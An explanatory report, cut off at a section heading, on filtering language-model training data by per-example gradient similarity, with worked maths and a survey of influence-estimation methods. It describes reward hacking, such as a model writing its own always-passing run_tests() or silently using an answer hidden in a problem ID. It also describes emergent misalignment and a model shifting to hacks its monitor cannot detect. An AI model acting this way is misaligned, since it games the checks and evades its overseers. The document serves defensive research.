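# Per-example gradient similarity as an online filter for undesirable training signal

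## What the filter does and what it assumes

Gradient-similarity filtering screens the data used to train a language model. Each training example changes the model slightly. The filter estimates the direction of that change and compares it with the direction in which known bad or known good examples would change the model. It then removes examples that would move the model in the bad direction or away from the good one, or reduces their influence. Most data filters select examples by their wording, but this one uses their estimated effect on the model.

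### How a model learns from an example

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine those probabilities.

Developers need a measure of error, called the loss, to adjust a model's parameters. For a language model, the loss on a passage is usually the sum of the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each correct next token. A token given a probability of 0.2 adds about 1.61 to the loss, while one given 0.9 adds about 0.11.

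The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter. Each number is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. Together, the numbers form an arrow in a space with one dimension per parameter, pointing in the direction in which the loss increases fastest. A gradient step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction by subtracting the gradient times a small number, the learning rate. Training repeats this step many thousands of times.

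Each training step averages the gradients of a batch of examples. The per-example gradient is the gradient of the loss on one example alone. With its sign reversed, it is that example's contribution to the step. Ordinary training software needs only the average and doesn't keep the per-example gradients, so a filter that scores single examples has to recover them.

Two kinds of training matter here. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on prompts paired with answers to imitate. These examples exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and an automatic check scores them, for instance by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running a program against tests. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, summarizes the method as a short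 cycle of sampling several answers to several questions, taking gradient steps towards the correct ones, and repeating with the same questions.

Each sampled answer or sequence of actions is a rollout, and its advantage is how much better or worse it scored than expected. Suppose a model tries one problem four times, and the check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one attempt succeeds, the average reward is 0.25, so the successful rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and the other three have −0.25 each. Some algorithms rescale these numbers. The update then makes the successful answer more likely and the other three less likely. So each rollout has a gradient, as a fine-tuning example does, but the advantage sets the gradient's sign and strength.

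### Two ways for training to go wrong

Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a flaw in the reward or the task, without doing the intended work. For example, in *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) gave a model programming problems and told it that the grader would call a function named run_tests(), which they did not show. The model can write its own run_tests() that accepts anything and collect the full reward for a wrong solution. Such tricks may be rare at first, but reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behavior more frequent.

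A model can hack its reward without revealing the exploit in its written reasoning. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, call this implicit reward hacking, as opposed to explicit reward hacking, in which the reasoning openly describes the exploit. They used mathematics prompts that contained the correct answer disguised as a problem ID. In one example, the model wrote a plausible derivation that ended in the planted answer, 6, and never mentioned the ID. Without the hint, it answered 5, which was wrong.

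Training on narrow data can cause emergent misalignment, which *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the domain of the fine-tuning data, and that is more than a loss of ability. A model that gives bad medical advice after training on bad medical advice does not count, because the behaviour is in the same domain as the data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When they asked it for ten ideas for making money quickly, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. They also produced emergent misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for wrong answers.

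### The procedure

The filter starts from a reference set, a small collection of examples that show either the behaviour to avoid (e.g. harmful answers) or the behaviour to keep (e.g. careful solutions written by people). It computes the gradient of each reference example and averages these gradients to get the reference direction. It then computes the gradient of every candidate training example and measures how closely that gradient aligns with the reference direction.

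The usual measure of similarity between two gradients is their dot product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Dividing the dot product by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a toy model has two parameters, and the average gradient of a reference set of harmful answers is (2, 1). A training example with gradient (1, 1) has a dot product of 3 and a cosine of about 0.95 with that average. A small training step on this example would also lower the loss on the harmful answers, making them more likely. An example with gradient (−1, 1) has a dot product of −1 and a cosine of about −0.32, and a small step on it would make the harmful answers slightly less likely. If the reference set contains good behaviour instead, low scores are the suspicious ones.

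The last step is to compare each score with a threshold and act on the result. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, use worked solutions that people prefer as their reference set, discard every rollout with a negative dot product, and weight the others in proportion to their scores. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, instead use unsafe answers as their reference set. They rank a whole fine-tuning dataset by similarity to it, remove the top 20 percent, and train on the rest. The threshold can therefore be a fixed value, such as zero, or a quota, which removes the same amount of data however much of it is bad.

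### Why not just read the data?

Reading the training data works well when bad examples look bad, but according to Reddy and colleagues, fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when no single example looks harmful. Domingues and colleagues list cases in which emergent misalignment arose from individually innocuous samples, including statements of aesthetic preference. Someone who checked such a dataset line by line would find nothing to remove. The gradient may provide the information that reading misses, since it describes a change to the model, which need not match how harmful the text looks.

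A content classifier, by contrast, gives a text the same score whichever model is about to train on it. The classifier may be a small model that detects toxic language or a large one that grades each example against a rubric. A gradient score depends on both the example and the model being trained, so the same text can produce a large gradient in one model and a small one in another that already predicts it well.

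A reasoning monitor also reads text, in this case the reasoning that the model writes before its answer, and flags signs of cheating. It can catch the explicit hack, but with the disguised problem ID the written reasoning looks like honest work, so the monitor has few signs to flag.

Gradient clipping is a routine way to stabilise training. When a gradient is longer than a set limit, the software shortens it to that limit without changing its direction. Clipping does not distinguish steps towards good behaviour from steps towards bad behaviour, which is the filter's only purpose.

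### During training or before it

An online filter scores examples during training, using the current model. At each training step, Shu and colleagues recompute the reference gradient with the current model and score the fresh rollouts against it. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) repeats the filtering in every round of reinforcement learning. Filtering in that setting largely has to be online, because the rollouts do not exist until the model produces them. The paper also points out that, unlike with a fixed dataset, removing one record alters the later data, because each rollout changes the model and the changed model then generates different rollouts. *RL-IF* (2026) sets out a way to estimate a record's effects on both the model and the later data, although the filter it tests leaves out the effect on later data.

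The alternative is to score the whole dataset once and then train. Reddy and colleagues do this, computing the scores with a model smaller than any they later train. In the experiments on disguised answers, Wang and colleagues use an approach between the two. They stop reinforcement learning partway, sample new answers, discard the suspected hacks, and fine-tune on the rest.

Most published tests apply the filter once, before training. The online tests come largely from research on making reinforcement learning faster or improving its results, with safety as one application among several. Neither body of work directly studied whether an online filter would keep undesirable behaviour out of a model, so answering that question requires combining evidence from both.

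### Measuring how well a filter sorts

The false positive rate is the share of good examples that the filter flags, and precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad. A filter can have a low false positive rate and still have low precision when bad examples are rare. For example, if 100 of 10,000 examples are bad, and the filter flags 80 of them along with 495 of the 9,900 good ones, its false positive rate is 5 percent but its precision is only about 14 percent.

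Both numbers depend on where the threshold lies, but the AUC does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing would give 0.5, and 1.0 means that every bad example scores higher than every good one. A high AUC shows that the scores help distinguish bad examples from good ones, but it does not show where to set the threshold or how much good data the filter would discard at a given threshold.

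### Six assumptions

The case for the filter is a chain of claims, and the procedure can go wrong at any of them.

1. An example's gradient predicts what training on it does. The gradient describes a very small step, taken from the current parameters, on that example alone. Real training takes larger steps on mixed batches, and it often uses an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the update to each parameter according to past gradients. The prediction has to survive all of this, and it has to hold for behaviour, which is what developers care about, as well as for the loss.

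2. Undesirable examples share a direction, and a small reference set captures it. Insecure code and a suggestion to rob a bank have hardly a word in common. The filter can connect them only if their gradients overlap. In the same way, a reference set built from the reward hacks that developers have already found must stand in for hacks that nobody has seen yet.

3. The score reflects that direction and not the size of the gradient, the length of the text or its fluency. In the toy model, making an example's gradient ten times longer makes its dot product ten times larger and leaves its cosine unchanged, so the choice of measure already matters. The cosine does not settle the question, because short answers or clumsy ones might share a direction of their own. If the bad examples in a test also happen to be the short ones, a filter that detects shortness will appear to detect harm.

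4. Some threshold separates good from bad at a tolerable cost. The scores of good and bad examples generally overlap, so every threshold lets some bad examples through and discards some good ones. The assumption is that developers can find a setting that removes enough of the harmful signal while the model still learns what it was supposed to learn.

5. The direction stays valid as the model changes. The reference direction comes from one set of parameters, and each training step replaces them. Reference drift is the resulting loss of validity. Recomputing the direction keeps it current with the parameters, at a price in computing time, but the reference examples may themselves stop resembling what the model now does wrong.

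6. The filter holds when someone or something works against it. A data supplier who knows about the filter could craft examples that score as harmless and do damage anyway. The model in training needs no such knowledge. If the filter removes the hacks that it recognises, the rewards for the remaining hacks still go through, and training favours those. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes this outcome for a filter that relied on a monitor's verdicts, where the model kept hacking almost exclusively in forms that the monitor could not detect. A filter that relies on gradients would create the same incentive.

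## What one example's gradient predicts about training

The filter's first assumption is that an example's gradient predicts the effect of training on that example. For a single small step, this follows from basic calculus. It is less certain for real training, which involves more than a single small step.

### From two gradients to a predicted change in loss

Let η be the learning rate, g the gradient of the loss on one training example, and r the gradient of the average loss on the reference set. A plain gradient step on the example moves the parameters by −ηg.

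Over a short enough distance, a smooth loss changes almost as if it were a straight slope, so its change is roughly the dot product of its gradient and the movement. Mathematicians call this a first-order Taylor approximation. For the reference loss it gives:

change in reference loss ≈ r · (−ηg) = −η (r · g)

A positive dot product therefore predicts a fall in the reference loss.

Suppose a model has two parameters, r is (3, 4) and η is 0.1. Three training examples then score as follows.

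| Example | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine | Predicted change in reference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| B | (10, 0) | 30 | 0.6 | −3 |
| C | (−4, 3) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The dot product and the cosine rank A and B in opposite orders. B's gradient is ten times as long as A's, so it has the larger dot product even though it points less directly along the reference. The dot product estimates how much the step would change the reference loss, while the cosine ignores the gradient's length.

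### Adding up the steps

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) extends this estimate to a whole training run with a method called TracIn. The paper starts from an ideal case in which each training step uses one example. It defines a training example's influence on a test example as the total drop in the test example's loss over the steps that used that training example. The influences of all training examples on a test example add up to the total drop in its loss over the whole run.

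TracIn replaces each drop with its first-order estimate, so the score is the sum of η (r · g) over the steps that used the example, with both gradients recomputed at each step. Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide a batch's effect among its examples, so Pruthi and colleagues divide the estimate, giving each example in a batch of size b its own dot product times η/b. Replaying every step is impractical, so their working version computes the gradients only at a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints.

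An online filter needs only the term of this sum for the step that training is about to take. Pruthi and colleagues checked such terms on a network with 240,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits. Across many update steps and 100 test images, the estimated and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.978. This strongly supports the formula, but they compared only the effects of whole batches, so they did not test how the estimate divides a batch's effect among its examples.

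### What the Hessian corrects

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from statistics into modern machine learning. Influence functions instead estimate how the loss on a test case would change if developers removed one example and retrained the model until its loss was as low as possible. Apart from a constant factor, the estimate is r · H⁻¹g, where H is the Hessian of the average training loss, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

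The inverse Hessian accounts for how the remaining examples limit the change in parameters when one example is removed. The parameters barely move in directions where the training loss curves sharply, because even a small step would raise the loss on the remaining examples, but they can move far in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Multiplying a gradient by H⁻¹ therefore shrinks it along the sharply curved directions relative to the flat ones.

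This can change the ranking completely. Suppose the training loss in the toy model curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, so that H has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. C, which had a dot product of zero, then ranks first with a score of 10.8, ahead of A with 3.38 and B with 3. A filter that uses the plain dot product in effect treats the loss as equally curved in every direction, which is harmless for predicting the next small step but matters for predicting the final model.

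The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, but neither is true of large language models. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is also impossible at their size, so researchers approximate it. TRAK, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, is one of several methods that reduce the computation by compressing gradients with random projections. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes a common test of such methods, which Park and colleagues also introduced. Researchers retrain the model on many subsets of the data, predict each resulting loss by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset, and correlate the predictions with the measured losses.

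### Why some methods discard the gradient's length

*Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) identifies a weakness in unnormalised scores called the low-loss penalty. An example that the model already predicts well usually has a short gradient, so its dot product is small and it ranks as unimportant. Bad examples can rank low for this reason too, because training on a group of similar ones teaches the model to predict them all.

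Hammoudeh and Lowd trained networks to sort 10,000 photographs into frogs and airplanes, some with 150 added images of handwritten zeros labelled as airplanes. Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while those trained with them always classified new zeros as airplanes. The 150 images had clearly caused this behaviour, yet no standard method for estimating influence consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples.

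The researchers then rescaled every gradient to length one, which turns the dot product into a cosine. With this change, all the methods consistently ranked zeros in the top five places. The best, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), is TracIn's checkpoint version with cosines in place of dot products. *RelatIF* (2020) made a related correction to influence functions, so that they selected examples more specific to the test case. Without it, they tended to select atypical or misclassified examples that had little to do with that case.

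The low-loss penalty is less of a problem for an online filter than for explaining a finished model, because a small gradient means the next step on that example will change the model little. But many small updates in the same direction can add up, even if each one scores below the filter's threshold.

The cosine discards gradient length, so it doesn't show that a step on B in the toy model lowers the reference loss about six times as much as a step on A. Discarding length by rescaling gradients can also favour short texts. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) used rescaled gradients to look for the sources of factual knowledge, and 22 percent of the top-ranked sentences were fragments with no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The paper attributes this to the rescaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

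Rescaling the whole gradient by a single factor also leaves imbalances between layers. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's image networks, the first and last layers held 0.04 percent of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length. They therefore also tested rescaling each layer separately, which usually performed best.

### Where the first-order estimate fails

The formula approximates the loss as linear, so it becomes less accurate as steps get longer. In the toy model, if the reference loss is half the squared distance from the origin and the parameters are at (3, 4), the gradient is also (3, 4). With η = 0.1, a step on B lowers the loss by 2.5 instead of the predicted 3, and a step on C raises it by 0.125 when the formula predicts no change. With η = 1, the formula predicts that a step on B will lower the loss by 30, but the step overshoots the lowest point and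 raises the loss by 20.

Examples also affect one another's influence. Suppose training takes two steps on B with η = 0.1, and B's own gradient stays the same. The first step lowers the reference loss by 2.5 and the second by 1.5, because the reference loss is less steep in that direction after the first step. Scoring both copies at the start would predict a total fall of 6, but the actual fall is 4. Earlier training can also increase an example's influence, as when the example has little effect until the model has learned something else.

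Such interactions complicate the usual ground truth for an example's influence, which is the effect of retraining without it. Pruthi and colleagues point out that if a dataset contains two near-copies of an example, deleting one may change nothing, even though the pair matters. Retraining would then make each copy look unimportant, while gradient similarity can give both a high score. Gradient similarity is therefore more useful for a filter that faces many similar bad examples.

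The optimiser is another source of error. On the first step, Adam and its variant AdamW rescale the gradient so that all its nonzero entries have roughly the same magnitude. In the toy model, this would turn A's gradient into (1, 1), B's into (1, 0) and C's into (−1, 1), before the usual sign reversal. Their dot products with the reference gradient become 7, 3 and 1, so A now scores higher than B, and C is no longer neutral.

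For this reason LESS (Xia et al., 2024), a method for selecting fine-tuning data, compares the reference gradient with the update Adam would make rather than with the raw gradient. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu et al., 2026) reports that the optimiser was the main mismatch between existing influence formulas and the training they were meant to describe.

### A negative result on large language models

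The best-known negative evidence comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues' *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, both with about 7 billion parameters, on mixtures of harmful and ordinary answers. For prompts that drew a harmful response, they used four methods to identify the training example that had most influenced the response. One method was the plain dot product of gradients, and two others added approximations of the inverse Hessian. The fourth compared the model's internal representations of the texts and didn't use gradients.

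The table gives the percentage of cases in which the top-ranked training example was a harmful one.

| Method and model | Half the data harmful | A quarter harmful | 8 percent harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product, Llama 2 | 95.0 | 29.2 | 0.1 |
| Gradient dot product, Mistral | 82.5 | 35.0 | 21.2 |
| Representation similarity, Llama 2 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.7 |
| Representation similarity, Mistral | 100 | 98.3 | 96.0 |

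Choosing an example at random would succeed about 8 percent of the time, so the dot product did much worse than chance on Llama 2. The Hessian-based methods did little better, scoring at most 7.3 percent on that model. Gradients also did poorly at matching sentences to others with the same emotion. The dot product was right 26.7 percent of the time on Llama 2, compared with 88.5 percent for representations. But on arithmetic problems, the dot product was right 98 percent of the time.

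These tests mostly checked whether the top-ranked example belonged to the expected category, rather than measuring influence by retraining. An arithmetic example from another category could have helped the model with a given problem. That objection is weaker for the harmful data. Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 0.48 percent of test requests after training on ordinary data alone, and to about 90 percent after training on a mixture of ordinary and harmful data. The harmful examples together caused this increase, but the gradient scores largely failed to identify them.

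Part of the failure may come from the low-loss penalty. On one prompt about insider trading, the dot product ranked an ordinary explanation of linear regression as the most influential example. An unrelated text with a large gradient could outrank the relevant ones, and rescaling might have helped.

Li and colleagues propose three causes: errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. To examine the third, they measured how far fine-tuning moved Llama 2's parameters. Harmful and ordinary data each moved them by about 0.13 but had opposite effects on safety. The model trained on a mixture of the two was equally far from the model trained on harmful data and the model trained on ordinary data, but it behaved like only the former.

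This shows that distance in parameter space predicts behaviour poorly. The filter instead measures movement along one chosen direction, and two models can move equally far in that direction while differing in many other ways. The objection therefore applies more to judging an example by how much it changes the parameters than to comparing its gradient with a reference.

### Checking estimates against retraining

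Koh and Liang first checked their predictions on small models. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the predicted effects of removing single examples closely matched the actual effects of retraining without them. For a neural network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.86 across the 100 examples with the largest predicted influence. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) describes later criticism that the match worsens as networks become deeper and wider.

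Retraining is a noisy test of a predicted effect. Two runs on identical data produce different models if the initial parameters or the order of the data differ, and this variation can hide the effect of one example. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports a correlation close to zero between predicted and measured effects in individual runs of a small network. The correlation became visible only after averaging over many random seeds. A low correlation in a single comparison therefore does not prove that the predictions are uninformative.

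Deng and colleagues avoided much of this noise by replaying the same run. They dropped one example from one update, repeated all the later steps as before, and measured the change in final loss. They compared these measured effects with two estimates that account for how the change carries through the rest of training. One assumed plain gradient descent, and the other used the actual AdamW updates. The table shows some of the Spearman correlations, which compare only how the estimates and measurements rank the examples.

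| Model and data | Learning rate | Estimate using AdamW | Estimate assuming plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.0001 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.00001 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Matching the optimiser nearly doubled the correlation for both language models, and lowering the learning rate also raised it. But the best result for Llama still gets much of the order wrong, and the ranking is weak at the highest learning rate. A filter based on raw gradients is closer to the estimate in the right-hand column, but it lacks that estimate's correction for later steps.

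An online filter only needs to predict the effect of one step. Deng and colleagues found that errors in predicting an example's effect build up with every step between training on the example and measuring the effect. In small image networks, their AdamW estimate ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when only a few steps remained, even at high learning rates. They also tested selecting data during training by scoring candidates on their expected effect a few steps later and keeping the best. In four settings, two of them with Llama, this matched or beat selecting data once from a completed run. They aimed to lower error on ordinary tasks and did not test reinforcement learning. The results support the filter's one-step prediction, but they do not show that removing harmful steps one at a time produces a safe model.

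Sindlinger and colleagues instead trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction. They kept the test cases that the model trained on the full data got right and the other model got wrong, so they knew the removed sentences mattered. For the largest model, between 30 and 86 percent of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the construction, even with the best method for each construction. Plain gradient similarity consistently did worse than the other two methods they compared, which both approximate the Hessian.

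Some of the apparent misses were reasonable. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "the boy hurt himself" is correct, although it contains no reflexive pronoun. An example can therefore influence a behaviour without belonging to the category a developer has in mind. This helps explain the poor scores in category tests, but it also means that a filter could remove useful examples because they indirectly support the unwanted behaviour.

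### Is a correct ranking enough?

The filter may still work without accurate effect sizes. If the worst examples rank first, a developer can remove them without knowing whether each would have changed the loss by 0.5 or by 3. Hammoudeh and Lowd's retraining experiments support this. For a chosen test image, they removed the top-ranked training images and trained 20 new models on the rest. With nearly all the gradient methods they tested, this raised the error on that image more than removing random images did. Rescaled scores worked at least as well as the original scores at every amount removed.

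The reply works best for a filter with a quota, like that of Reddy and colleagues. It is weaker for a filter that cuts at zero, like that of Shu and colleagues, which also depends on predicting the sign correctly. Suppose three examples have predicted benefits of 3, 2 and 1, but their true effects are 1, −1 and −3. The predictions rank the examples perfectly, but because all three are positive, the filter keeps the two harmful examples. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn that rank correlations can hide sign reversals and effects close to zero. A correlation over the whole dataset can also be high when the ranking is wrong among the few examples a quota removes.

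Even a good ranking of individual examples may not identify the best group to remove, because the examples' joint effect can differ from the sum of their scores. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues used a Hessian-based method to rank training documents by their influence on toxic output. Removing the top 10 percent before training a 160-million-parameter model reduced toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33 percent but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

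Much of the trouble was that common function words and isolated odd tokens in harmless text raised document scores, just as toxic passages did. Coalson and colleagues subtracted the gradients of non-toxic text and penalised small clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2 percent of the total, instead of deleting whole documents. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to 1 billion parameters, while their fluency stayed within the limits set by the baseline.

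## Computing a gradient for every example at training speed

Ordinary training doesn't keep the per-example gradients that the filter needs, and computing them separately is slow and takes far too much memory. Researchers avoid this by calculating the dot products without forming the gradients or by compressing each gradient to a tiny fraction of its size.

### What separate gradients would cost

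Training software computes gradients by backpropagation. It runs a batch forward through the network to get the loss, then works back from the last layer to the first, calculating how the loss depends on each layer's outputs and parameters. Graphics processors (GPUs) are fast because they handle the whole batch at once. For each layer, a single matrix multiplication computes the examples' gradients and adds them up, so the individual gradients are never stored in memory.

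The simplest way to compute per-example gradients is to backpropagate each example alone. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that this takes one backward pass per example and loses the benefit of batch processing. With 128 examples in a batch, training would be at least 128 times slower.

Memory is the other obstacle. In a model with a billion parameters, one gradient takes 4 GB at four bytes per number. Storing a separate gradient for each example in a batch of 128 would take 512 GB, more than six times the memory of an 80 GB A100 GPU. Storing the gradients of a million examples would take 4 million GB.

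### The factored dot product

Most of a language model's parameters are in linear layers, which multiply an input vector by a table of weights. Let a be a layer's input and W its weights, so that output j is the sum of W_jk a_k over all k. Let e_j be the rate at which the loss changes with output j. Increasing W_jk slightly changes output j by a_k times as much, so the gradient entry for that weight is:

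∂loss/∂W_jk = e_j a_k

The layer's gradient is therefore the outer product of e and a, a table of each entry of e multiplied by each entry of a. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, but only 8,192 numbers determine its gradient.

If a second example has input a′ and error vector e′, the dot product of the two gradients is:

Σ_j Σ_k (e_j a_k)(e′_j a′_k) = (e · e′)(a · a′)

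Suppose a = (1, 2), e = (3, 1), a′ = (2, 0) and e′ = (1, −1). The gradients are tables with rows (3, 6) and (1, 2) for the first example, and (2, 0) and (−2, 0) for the second. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 6 + 0 − 2 + 0 = 4. The shortcut multiplies a·a′ = 2 by e·e′ = 2, which also gives 4, without forming either table.

Backpropagation already produces a and e. Wang, Mittal and colleagues add the reference examples to the training batch, so one backward pass yields these vectors for both sets of examples. They then reuse the vectors to compute the parameter update from the training examples alone. They call this method the ghost dot-product, after a similar trick in privacy-preserving training. On a small GPT-2 model, training with these scores ran at close to normal speed, and more than 30 times faster than when each example's gradient was computed separately.

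Text makes the calculation longer, because each token has its own input and error vector and the layer's gradient is the sum of their outer products. The dot product of two examples then becomes a sum over every pair of tokens:

Σ_t Σ_u (e_t · e′_u)(a_t · a′_u)

Two texts of 2,000 tokens have 4 million such pairs, so the shortcut loses its advantage on long texts. *Filter-then-Weight* (2026) reduces this computation by combining the validation examples before processing individual training examples. For instance, if R is the layer's total reference gradient, an example's score is the sum of e_t · (R a_t) over its tokens, which requires no pairwise comparisons.

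### Choosing data at every training step

*GREATS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used the factored dot product to select data during training. At each step, the algorithm scores a batch of candidates against a few validation examples, which serve as a reference set of good behaviour. It picks the highest scorer, lowers the scores of candidates with similar gradients to avoid choosing several near-copies, and repeats until it has enough examples for the update. Training with this selection took about as long as ordinary training.

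The gains in later tests were small. In *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) kept 64 of 128 candidates at each step while fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B. GREATS averaged 54.6 percent across four tests of knowledge and skills, compared with 54.2 percent for training on all 128 and 52.6 percent for a random half.

The paper's own method, LOOM, averaged 56.5 percent without any reference set. It compares each example with the average of the others in its batch. Including the example itself would favour large, noisy gradients, because a gradient's dot product with itself is its squared length. LOOM selected deliberately mislabelled examples at less than a fifth of the rate at which they occurred in the data. But the method relies on most of the batch being good. If most rollouts in a batch were reward hacks, the honest ones would look like outliers.

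These methods must also account for the optimiser. Adam multiplies each gradient entry by its own factor, m_jk, so the double sum no longer splits into two dot products unless each m_jk is the product of a row factor and a column factor. *PRISM* (2026) uses an approximation of this kind, rescaling the input and error vectors before multiplying them. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) adapts the method of Wang, Mittal and colleagues to Adam, and *OPUS* (2026) does something similar for selecting pre-training data. A filter that forms the total reference gradient R could instead apply Adam's factors directly to R.

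### Compressing gradients

The factored dot product works on vectors that are in memory during a training step. To compare a whole dataset with several reference sets, perhaps chosen later, developers need to store something for each example, such as a shortened version of its gradient. Random projection produces this much shorter vector by multiplying the gradient by a fixed matrix of random numbers. If the random numbers have the right scale, dot products between the short vectors equal the original ones on average.

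The table of random numbers can itself be too large. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, calculate that reducing the gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model to about 4,000 numbers would need a 128-terabyte table. Their method, LoGra, uses two small tables per layer to shorten the input and error vectors separately before forming their outer products. If both vectors are shortened to 32 numbers, the layer's gradient becomes a 32-by-32 table of 1,024 numbers. LoGra never forms the full gradient, and its projection tables take about 1 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model.

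On one A100, LoGra processed up to 4,696 tokens per second with Llama 3 8B. At that speed a billion tokens take about 59 hours, and the compressed gradients filled 3.5 terabytes.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses the gradients further by approximating each projected table as the outer product of two vectors (a rank-1 approximation). A 32-by-32 table then takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024, and the dot product of two such tables is again the product of two short dot products.

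Rank-1 versions of the projected gradients lose a lot of detail. In OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, they kept only 31 to 39 percent of the squared length. But the saved space allows a larger projection. Li, Le and colleagues tested this by training the model for one more step on the examples ranked most influential for an answer and measuring how much the answer's probability rose. With a larger projection, the examples LoRIF ranked highest raised the probability 1.8 times as much as LoGra's did, and LoRIF used about 40 percent as much storage as LoGra.

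### A million examples in an hour

Compressing gradients saves storage, but the software still has to backpropagate every example. Li, Le and colleagues needed 67 to 72 hours on one H200 GPU to process 2.2 million examples with OLMo 3, and the compression method barely affected the time.

Reddy and colleagues therefore shortened the backward pass. Their method, SimpleLoRIF, keeps LoRIF's 64 numbers per layer but computes gradients only for the last four transformer blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up a language model. The forward pass still runs through the whole network, but the backward pass, which normally takes about twice as long, stops after four blocks. SimpleLoRIF also stores less for each example, so batches can be larger.

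The number of blocks was chosen by testing, on mathematics problems, how well similarity to the training data predicted which problems a model would newly solve after training. Four blocks gave an AUC of 0.684 and a 91.53 percent speed-up over using the whole network. Two blocks gave an AUC of 0.65, and six or eight added little.

With this method and a model of 0.6 billion parameters, eight H100 GPUs processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in 1 hour and 1 minute, or about 32 examples per second on each GPU.

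SimpleLoRIF also drops the inverse Hessian that LoGra and LoRIF approximate, because Reddy and colleagues only need to rank the examples. But this can make the ranking worse. In the one-step test on OLMo 3, which depends only on which examples rank highest, plain dot products achieved about three quarters of LoGra's effect with the same storage. On GPT-2, they predicted the results of retraining on subsets of the data much less accurately than LoGra, with a correlation of 0.06 compared with 0.31.

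### How much noise projection adds

If two gradients have a cosine of zero, their cosine after random projection to d dimensions is still zero on average, but any single value is typically off by about 1/√d. The projected cosine is a sum of d products, each about 1/d in size with a random sign. Because the signs partly cancel, the sum is only about √d times the size of one product, or √d/d = 1/√d. The error is about 0.09 at d = 128 and 0.004 at d = 65,536.

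An error of 0.09 in a cosine can hide a real effect. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted behaviour, which was to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". In three training runs, the gradient for producing "QZXBT" had cosines of only 0.11 to 0.30 with a matching reference direction. Nautiyal kept 65,536 dimensions because the noise at 128 dimensions would have been comparable to the signal.

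Noise matters more in large datasets because a filter selects the most extreme scores. Among a million unrelated examples, the highest cosine would be about 0.4 by chance at d = 128, but only about 0.02 at d = 65,536. If the filter's quota is small, these chance matches could fill much of it.

The evidence on how large a projection needs to be is mixed. Reddy and colleagues found that projection size had little effect in their mathematics test. But for LoGra on GPT-2, Li, Le and colleagues found that the correlation with retraining rose from 0.14 to 0.31 when they increased the projection from 2,304 to 36,864 numbers in the largest layers. The tests differ so much that a result from one may not carry over to the other, or to finding harmful data.

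### Why the sketch must cover all the parameters

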